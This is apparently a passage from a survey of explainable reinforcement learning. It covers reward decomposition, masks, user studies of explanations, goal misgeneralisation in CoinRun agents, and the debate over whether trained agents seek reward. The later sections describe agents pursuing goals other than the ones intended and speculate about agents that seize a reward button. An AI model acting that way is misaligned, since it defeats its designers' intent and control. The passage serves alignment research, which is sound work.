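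Qian and colleagues summarise this dependence over a whole game by averaging the absolute size of each feature's credits. Averaging the credits themselves would not work under conditional hiding. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's credits for an action always average to zero over the states, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Each credit measures a deviation from the agent's average behaviour, and these deviations cancel. This result also holds for predictions, but not for the return. Absolute values avoid the cancellation but don't show whether a feature made an action more or less probable.

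One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C, chose the same action at every step of the recorded games, and all its credits were negligible. This is correct for a policy whose action never varies, as in Gridworld-A. Always going north was the best policy there, but a Ms. Pac-Man agent that always pushes the joystick the same way soon gets stuck against a wall. Credits for the policy alone are negligible in both cases, so they don't distinguish the good policy from the bad one. *ReShap* measures the return each tree earns when it replaces the network, but it does not divide that return among the features.

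## Splitting expected reward by source, and what users learn from it

SVERL divides a return among the features the agent observes, while *reward decomposition* divides it among the kinds of reward. When a Ms. Pac-Man agent turns left, it may be going after dots, chasing a ghost it can eat or avoiding one that would kill it, and a single action value doesn't show which. Reward decomposition keeps the kinds of reward separate during training, so the network predicts each one.

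### One forecast for each kind of reward

The method needs a reward that is a sum of named parts. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had programmers label such parts in programs that learn some of their own decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, then worked out how to compare two actions part by part. If $c$ runs over the parts,

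$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the expected return when only rewards of kind $c$ count. The agent takes the action with the highest total. The *reward difference explanation* of why it prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ is the list of differences

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man network makes these invented forecasts:

| | Dots | Blue ghosts | Dying | Total |
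|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 6 | −3 | 7 |
| Up | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

The agent goes left mainly for the ghosts, at the price of a greater risk of dying. With three parts the whole list is easy to read, but some games have more than ten. The *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens it. Let $d$ be the total size of the negative differences. The reasons in favour are the smallest set of parts that outweighs them:

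$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d.$$

Here $d = 2$, so the ghosts alone are enough and the dots drop out. A second set contains the drawbacks that make every reason in $\text{MSX}^+$ necessary. Let $v$ be the sum of the differences in $\text{MSX}^+$ without the smallest one. Then

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v.$$

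Here $\text{MSX}^+$ contains only one reason, so $v$ is 0 and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains the risk of dying. If the difference for dying were −5.5 instead of −2, the ghosts would no longer be enough, and $\text{MSX}^+$ would also contain the dots. Then $v$ would be $6 - 1 = 5$, which is less than the 5.5 for dying, so the agent's choice would need the dots.

### Forecasts, and how they go wrong

The differences add up exactly to the margin by which one action beats the other, so given the forecasts, they fully explain the choice. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue that the parts therefore reflect the agent's true decision-making, whereas a saliency map may not. This is right about the last step, in which the agent adds up the parts and takes the action with the largest total. But the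 bars don't show which pixels led the network to forecast 6 for the ghosts.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* shows that value decomposition also works in an actor-critic. There, the critic forecasts reward and the actor chooses the move, so the actor may not choose the move with the highest forecast.

In Beechey and colleagues' terms, the bars show predictions. They are accurate about the return only where the network's forecasts are, and this depends on how the network learned them. Training moves each part towards the target

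$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a').$$

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three methods, which differ only in the next action $a'$:

- *HRA*, the hybrid reward architecture, lets each part use the action that is best for that part alone.
- *drSARSA* uses the action that the agent takes next during training, including random exploratory moves.
- *drQ* uses the action with the highest total over all parts, which is the one the trained agent would take.

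HRA's forecasts can contradict one another. In Cliffworld, a small grid with gold bars, treasure, cliffs and a monster, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 and kept walking into the wall. Moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the game. For the move into the wall, the treasure part forecast that the agent would still collect the treasure afterwards, while the gold part forecast that it would go and collect gold. The agent could not do both, but HRA added the two forecasts, so walking into the wall scored higher than taking the treasure.

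Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the true values exactly. The deep versions of drQ and drSARSA made forecasts very close to those values, while HRA's forecasts stayed far off. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that drQ converges to the correct parts when it stores every value in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

They did not check the forecasts this way in Lunar Lander, a game where the agent fires engines to land a craft. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to land safely, yet the differences between actions came almost entirely from shaping rewards for lower speed and for approaching the landing pad. The penalty for crashing hardly mattered, even near the ground.

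Potential-based shaping shifts all the action values in a state equally, so it could not produce this pattern if the forecasts were right. Either these shaping rewards can change which actions are best, or the network's forecasts of them are wrong. An engineer would want to know in either case, and a single action value would have hidden the problem.

The split also exposed an error in the HRA agent, which forecast large positive totals for parts of the reward that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

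The designer chooses how to split the reward. If the designer of the Ms. Pac-Man agent had counted dots and blue ghosts together as "eating", the table would contain one difference of 6, and nobody could tell that ghosts account for most of it. Some rewards have no natural split. If a car earns points for speed only while it is in the right lane, its reward cannot be written as a speed part plus a lane part.

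### A mask for each kind of reward

Neither bar charts of expected reward by source nor heat maps alone show both the rewards and the pixels. Several later works pair the bar charts with another type of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) connect rewards to pixels with their main method, R-Mask, which learns one mask for each part of the reward.

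The network first turns the frame into a set of feature maps $\psi(s)$. Each mask $m_i$ keeps some of them, and a small network $\hat r_i$ predicts one part of the reward from what is left. Training shrinks the gap between the sum of the predictions and the reward that the game returned:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i \hat r_i\big(m_i(s) \odot \psi(s),\, a\big) - r \Big\rVert.$$

Other terms in the objective favour small masks with little overlap. Another makes the feature maps insensitive to the displayed score, which Lu and colleagues regard as an effect of good play, never a cause. R-Mask then trains a separate action value on each predicted part of the reward. It does all of this while the agent learns, so it builds a new agent and cannot explain an existing one.

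In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing animal. The agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. R-Mask receives only the total reward, and the researchers worked out after training which mask belonged to which part. One mask covered the gopher and the farmer, and the other covered the ground. In one frame the agent moved left instead of moving left and striking:

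| | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and strike | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | 0.396 | −0.047 | 0.349 |

The preference comes from the gopher part of the expected reward. In the next frame, which earned both rewards, R-Mask predicted 0.827 for the gopher and 0.199 for the ground. Lu and colleagues conclude that the agent was manoeuvring to earn both rewards. The numbers fit this account, but Atrey and colleagues asked researchers to test such claims by changing the game, and here nobody moved the gopher to see what the agent would do.

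The masks also describe the reward predictors more directly than the agent, because the action values in R-Mask use the full feature maps. When the researchers gave the action values only the masked features, the agent chose the same action as it did with the full maps on 84.6% of Gopher frames and 65.8% of Ms. Pac-Man frames. Leakage is also possible, because the reward predictors train together with the masks.

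In Ms. Pac-Man, the three parts of the reward were dots (0.25 each), energy pills (1) and ghosts (5). The masks for ghosts and pills often looked alike, and predictions for the dots were poor. Lu and colleagues say the masks are similar because the agent can eat a ghost only after a pill, and that this violates their assumption that the reward is additive. But the reward is still additive, since a ghost and a pill together earn 6. This case instead violates the assumption that each part of the reward has its own separate causes in the picture.

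Even when the causes of reward are separate, different splits can add up to the same total. The researchers also tested R-Mask on a 4 by 4 grid with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2, where the correct masks are known. For a move that earns nothing, R-Mask predicted 0.312 for one part and −0.295 for the other. R-Mask only has to match the total, where these errors nearly cancel. The errors are similar for all moves, so they also nearly cancel when two actions are compared.

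R-Mask's treasure mask also kept some of the monster's coordinates. Q-Mask, a variant that receives the separate rewards and computes each action value from only its own masked input, found the right coordinates on this grid. On the Atari games, Q-Mask's masks were less distinct and its agents scored lower. R-Mask therefore looked more convincing on those games, but nobody knows the correct masks for them.

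### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

Such explanations can be accurate without helping people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps and reward bars in a laboratory study with 124 participants, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. They followed an agent through a simple strategy game with 14 decisions. At each one, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. A neural network predicted six kinds of reward for each attack, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

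One group of participants saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, a third group also saw reward bars, and a fourth group also saw both. At each decision, participants first predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

Participants who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw only the game ($p = 0.005$). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers compared all participants who saw bars, with or without maps, to everyone else, the bars had a significant effect ($p = 0.012$). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant ($p = 0.086$).

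Participants seemed to learn different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants saw maps, so at least 10 of those 15 would have seen them by chance roughly 15% of the time. The researchers also picked these topics from a longer list because the groups differed on them.

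The clearest case involves an error in the agent's forecasts. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friendly fort if it had another option, yet it forecast heavy penalties for damage to friends, even when it attacked enemies. It learned with a version of drSARSA, so its forecasts included the random attacks on friends that it made while exploring. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed this "paranoia". One of them worked out that the agent assigned a positive value to its own destruction because survival might force it to attack friends later. The bars correctly showed the values the agent used to choose its actions, although those values did not accurately predict its return.

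Better descriptions did not lead to more accurate predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. In two situations where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, every group did worse than if they had guessed randomly among the four quadrants. In three others, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate, and those who saw only the game were the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to consider every map and bar, while people without explanations applied a simple rule, such as "it attacks the weakest enemy", which happened to be right.

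For people who saw both explanations, the extra time needed was also greater than the extra time for maps and the extra time for bars added together. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for all the other groups combined. The prediction task was also hard because participants had to predict before they saw the explanation for that decision, so it tested whether they could apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

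*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested saliency maps in Pac-Man. Participants who saw maps of the important objects predicted the agent's behaviour about as well as those who saw plain screenshots. The results varied considerably between trials, so the average may hide situations in which the maps help. Neither study supports the expectation that a person who knows which objects matter to the network can predict what it will do next.

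### Judging what an agent wants and how good it is

People may also need to compare agents. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students clips of two Breakout agents, one trained with hint pixels and one trained without useful hints. The share who correctly picked the second agent as more robust rose from 35.5% with plain clips to 58.1% with saliency maps. Every student saw the plain clips first, so some of the gain may come from a second viewing. Reliance on the hint pixels was also unusually easy to spot, since they have no role in the game.

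Huber, Weitz and colleagues used a harder comparison in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents, one on the normal reward, one rewarded only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost. Their 133 online participants watched short clips of the agents' games, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This method picks varied moments when the agent's estimated values for its actions differ widely, so a wrong choice would lose a lot of reward. Half of the participants saw saliency maps overlaid on the clips.

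Participants who saw the chosen moments were significantly better at naming the objects that mattered to each agent. Without saliency maps, they were also significantly better at choosing which of two agents should play for them. The maps made no significant difference to either task, though two weaker trends favoured them. Written descriptions were best when maps accompanied the chosen moments, and maps seemed to help people who compared agents from random clips.

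Most participants didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. One wrote that they did not know whether a good player should look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area. Huber and colleagues point out that in image classification a reader only has to recognise the highlighted object, but with an agent the reader must also work out how that object affects the agent's later play.

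Reward bars did much better in two online studies by Septon and colleagues. One used a highway simulator and had 127 participants, and the other used Ms. Pac-Man and had 159. The agents differed in how strongly their rewards favoured, for example, speed over lane changes, or power pills over ordinary ones. Participants judged which of two kinds of reward an agent prioritised. They saw either important or randomly chosen moments, as videos or as still images with reward bars.

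The bars improved the answers in both studies, however the researchers had chosen the moments ($p < 0.02$ on the highway, $p < 0.001$ in Ms. Pac-Man). On its own, choosing important moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding it to the bars brought no significant gain overall, although it may help when an agent's priorities are close together. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. For this agent, people who saw bars with important moments got 55% of the answers right, compared with 44% for those who saw bars with random moments.

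This is good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that they learn from them how the agent behaves. Participants had to say which kind of reward came first, and the bars show the kinds of reward side by side. Septon and colleagues suggest that the bars may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which are the source of the bars.

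Septon and colleagues trained their agents to learn each part of the reward separately, using the HRA update that Juozapaitis and colleagues criticise. Septon and colleagues checked that splitting the reward did not make the highway agent play worse, but an agent can play well while its separate forecasts are wrong. In that case, a participant could get full marks for reading a forecast that did not match the rewards the agent later collected. The test also does not show whether people given the bars could predict the agent's next move, a task on which bars had helped little in Anderson and colleagues' study.

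### Feeling satisfied with an explanation

Users' satisfaction and confidence ratings followed their performance only loosely. In the highway task, both ratings were about the same with and without reward bars, although people with bars gave better answers. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw only videos of important moments gave significantly worse answers than those with bars but were about as satisfied, with average ratings between 5.34 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale. Only the group with randomly drawn videos gave a lower average rating, 4.93.

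*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar result for teams of agents. Its 20 participants each used two kinds of summary of how a team divides its tasks. The new summary helped them answer questions about how the agents coordinate, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers suggest this is because the older summary looked like a familiar flowchart. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference, though the improvement in answers was large enough to detect.

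## Whether the agent pursues its training reward

Many participants in Anderson and colleagues' study wrote that the agent they had watched maximises its score. Yang and colleagues similarly call maximum reward the "intrinsic goal" of reinforcement learning agents in general. If this were true, their case for explaining agents by reward would be much stronger.

The *training reward* is the function that scored the agent's behaviour during training. The *learned goal* is the outcome that the trained network steers towards, which can be seen in how it behaves in new situations. An agent can earn a high return under its training reward while steering towards something else that always accompanied the reward during training.

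### Agents that run past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a case from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained actor-critic agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in random places.

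The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralisation**, which happens when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. An agent that died at the first enemy would instead have shown a failure of capability.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of whether the agent pursues its training reward, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. In a repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's better avoidance of monsters and lava could account for the difference.

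Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere in a level.

The learned goal can also be an object instead of a place. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues put the agents in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

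An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. It is less clear that this agent made a mistake, because its training reward never distinguished colour from shape, and only the designer's intention makes one choice correct.

To define the difference between a changed goal and a lost skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two ways of accounting for the agent's path $\tau$:

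$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and uses the probability of the path for an agent pursuing each one. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, fixed rules for reacting to an observation. The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the test is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

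On a 20 by 20 grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. But the researchers had scripted these paths, and the sums are intractable for games with pixels. The definition also leaves open how low a reward must be to count as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

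### Two goals with one training reward

Compare a network that goes to the coin whenever it is on the screen, and otherwise runs right, with one that always runs right. Suppose both get past every obstacle:

| Level | Reward of the coin-seeker | Reward of the right-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | 10 | 10 |
| Coin elsewhere | 10 | 10 if the coin is in its way, otherwise 0 |

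An experimenter has to move the coin to tell these networks apart. Both run right all the time in the training levels, and no amount of action or reward data from those levels can distinguish them. Masks don't help either, because if a mask hides the coin in a training level, the coin-seeker runs right as it does when no coin is in view, and picks up the coin anyway. The smallest mask therefore leaves out the coin for both networks, whether it has to preserve the action or the reward.

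Rare exceptions in training may not be enough to separate the goals. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 2% of training levels and the right-runner misses it in half of them. Its average reward is then 9.9 instead of 10, so changing its behaviour would improve average reward only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal on average when the levels that expose it are rare enough. It proposes minimising the largest expected *regret* instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return earned. Missing a coin gives a regret of 10, however rare such levels are. Training must still include these levels for the regret to be detected. However, the experiment with 2% random coins suggests that a difference of about 1% in average reward can be enough to change what a network learns.

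Identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour alone requires strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists them: the observer sees everything, the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly, and the observer can design new environments to test it in. CoinRun agents violate the assumption of perfect generalisation.

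The value estimate forecasts reward, but in CoinRun it was wrong about the reward and a poor guide to what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the agent had been steering towards the highest estimate, it would have stopped there, but all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

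### Changing the network instead of the level

Moving the coin shows what an agent does but not how its network produces that behaviour. Action matching has the same limit. Some researchers therefore study a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between the input and the output. They look for activations that track something in the game, change them or the weights that act on them, and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

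Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a CoinRun agent that failed in only about one level in 200. They combined the channels of one hidden layer into a few features and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the value estimate. Several of the features detected particular objects, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies. The researchers then edited the weights by hand to make the agent blind to one kind of hazard, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. These are the percentages of levels it failed, by cause:

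| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

After the first edit, the agent collided with buzzsaws far more often, even though they were still on the screen, and avoided enemies as well as before. A mask could show that the buzzsaw's pixels matter, but this experiment also identifies part of the network that carries the information. The edited agent, which could still see the buzzsaws on the screen, failed much less often than the original agent did when they were invisible, so the network had other ways of detecting them.

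An agent whose network detects coins does not necessarily pursue them. In one frame, the network misidentified a curved shape in the background as a coin, and its critic's estimate of the chance of success rose from 95% to 98%, but the agent's behaviour did not change. This critic, trained by Hilton and colleagues, responded to coins, unlike the one that Langosco and colleagues tested. One therefore cannot infer what a CoinRun critic responds to from the reward alone. The two networks also differed in architecture and in the version of the game, and Hilton and colleagues trained theirs for about ten times as long.

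The method also depends on what the network learned. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on only 100 levels, the features mostly picked out irrelevant background objects, and the agents completed fewer than two thirds of unseen levels.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere and selected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three measures of distance among the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split. Straight-line distance to the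 cheese mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

The researchers examined a layer halfway through the network with 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. In 11 of the channels, activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most probable action where the routes split changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%, so the channels mainly carried the cheese's position but also something else.

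Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, at a position corresponding to another part of the maze. The agent often walked to that part and ignored the real cheese. This is good evidence that later layers use the marked position as a destination. Matching actions on masked frames could not have shown this, because the experimenters left the frame unchanged and altered only the activation.

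The edits gave only partial control. Agents often ignored marked positions far from the usual route to the corner, much as they sometimes ignored the cheese. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other circuits that track it. The researchers also recorded how the activations differed with and without cheese in a maze. In mazes with cheese, subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

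In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's recurrent memory had a set of activations for each square of the board. The researchers trained *linear probes*, very simple classifiers, to predict from a square's activations which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds of probe did far better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

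The predictions across the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate as it waited. In some levels, a predicted route first ran into an obstacle and then changed to a longer route.

To test whether these routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long path to the same result. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probes' vector for "never" to the activations of squares on the short path, and the vector for the direction of the long path to the activations at its start. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors of similar size. Similar edits to a box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of levels, compared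 with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

The probes predict many steps ahead, whereas an action-matching mask applies to one frame. But the probes show where a box will go, not yet what goal the route serves. Identifying the goal would require levels that, like those with the moved coin, separate a box being on a target from everything else that accompanied it in training.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether goals can be found inside networks at all. Its experiment used up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two classification tasks. A probe trained to identify a network's task from its weights failed. The paper argues that goals have no distinctive code because so many different weights can serve the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect one pattern to mark a goal in every network. It counts less against Mini and colleagues, whose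 result doesn't depend on different networks sharing a code. They looked at activations in one network and tested their interpretation by changing those activations.

### What the training reward predicts

The training reward can still help to explain an agent. Hilton and colleagues' agent completed about 99.5% of its levels, so the forecast "it will avoid the hazards and reach the coin" is correct for almost any new level of the same kind. This one-sentence forecast requires no access to the network, whereas even someone with thousands of accurate masks would find it hard to predict how a level will end. Philosophers and economists have long assigned goals to agents because goals help to predict and explain what agents do.

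Designers also need to look at the reward to find out what went wrong, as with the Ms. Pac-Man agents that ignored ghosts. In CoinRun, running past the coin is a failure only because the designer wanted the agent to get the coin, and nothing inside the network marks running past it as a failure.

However, "it will run to the end of the level" is just as short and predicts behaviour on the training levels just as well. That the reward also predicts behaviour on those levels is therefore not evidence that the network pursues the coin, and once the coin moves, the prediction based on reward is the less accurate of the two. A designer would like to predict the new behaviour from the training history. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in a deliberately simple setting, with agents that learn to pursue one object, or first one object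 and then another.

### Reward as a cause of the network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner makes the broader argument that training with reward will not generally produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In the policy-gradient methods he discusses, the reward determines how much each update strengthens the tendencies that led to an action. The reward therefore shapes the finished network, but the network need not contain any representation of it.

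His example is a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

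One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in training is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. The agents that ran to the end of the level fit this reply well. But Turner's claim is not limited to goal misgeneralisation. A CoinRun agent that found the coin wherever it was would have learned the intended goal, but it would still be seeking coins rather than reward.

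Turner's conclusion is hard to dispute for the frozen networks in this kind of experiment, because they do not receive the reward as an input. The published replies mostly concern more capable agents that know how their training works.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions because they lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour choosing actions for reward over time. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent that already cares about the task may avoid situations where getting reward differs from completing the task, so training never corrects it. Christiano thought this would work only if the reward matched completion of the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. CoinRun meets this condition by design,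 since the agent gets the reward exactly when it touches the coin, but a person who rates an agent's work will sometimes reward work that only looks finished.

Wei Dai described how an agent might come to seek reward. Suppose it receives the reward as an input, notices that its behaviour affects the reward, and considers whether to increase it. An update that made the agent slightly more inclined to do so would raise its future reward. Quintin Pope objected that ordinary policy-gradient training cannot strengthen a choice that the agent never tries. Matthew Gray doubted that this offers much protection, because one try might be enough.

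Others thought Turner had overstated how new or general his point was. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk said they had already distinguished what training optimises from what the trained system pursues in their earlier paper on learned optimisation. Richard Ngo suggested distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target, since "the agent's target" can mean either. This would also remove much of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. PPO adjusts the weights to increase reward, and what the resulting policy pursues remains an open question.

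Byrnes also objected that reinforcement learning is too varied for claims about all its agents, and in 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a later discussion thread, cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest exceptions are systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because predicted reward then affects every decision. Langosco, Hilton and Mini, each with colleagues, studied networks trained with PPO, so their results provide little evidence about such systems.

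A DQN is harder to classify. It has no planner, but it chooses the action with the highest estimated return. Whether it "pursues reward" in a new level depends on what its estimates respond to there. If they depended on the end wall, as the CoinRun critic's did, the network would head for the wall even though its outputs would still be estimates of return.
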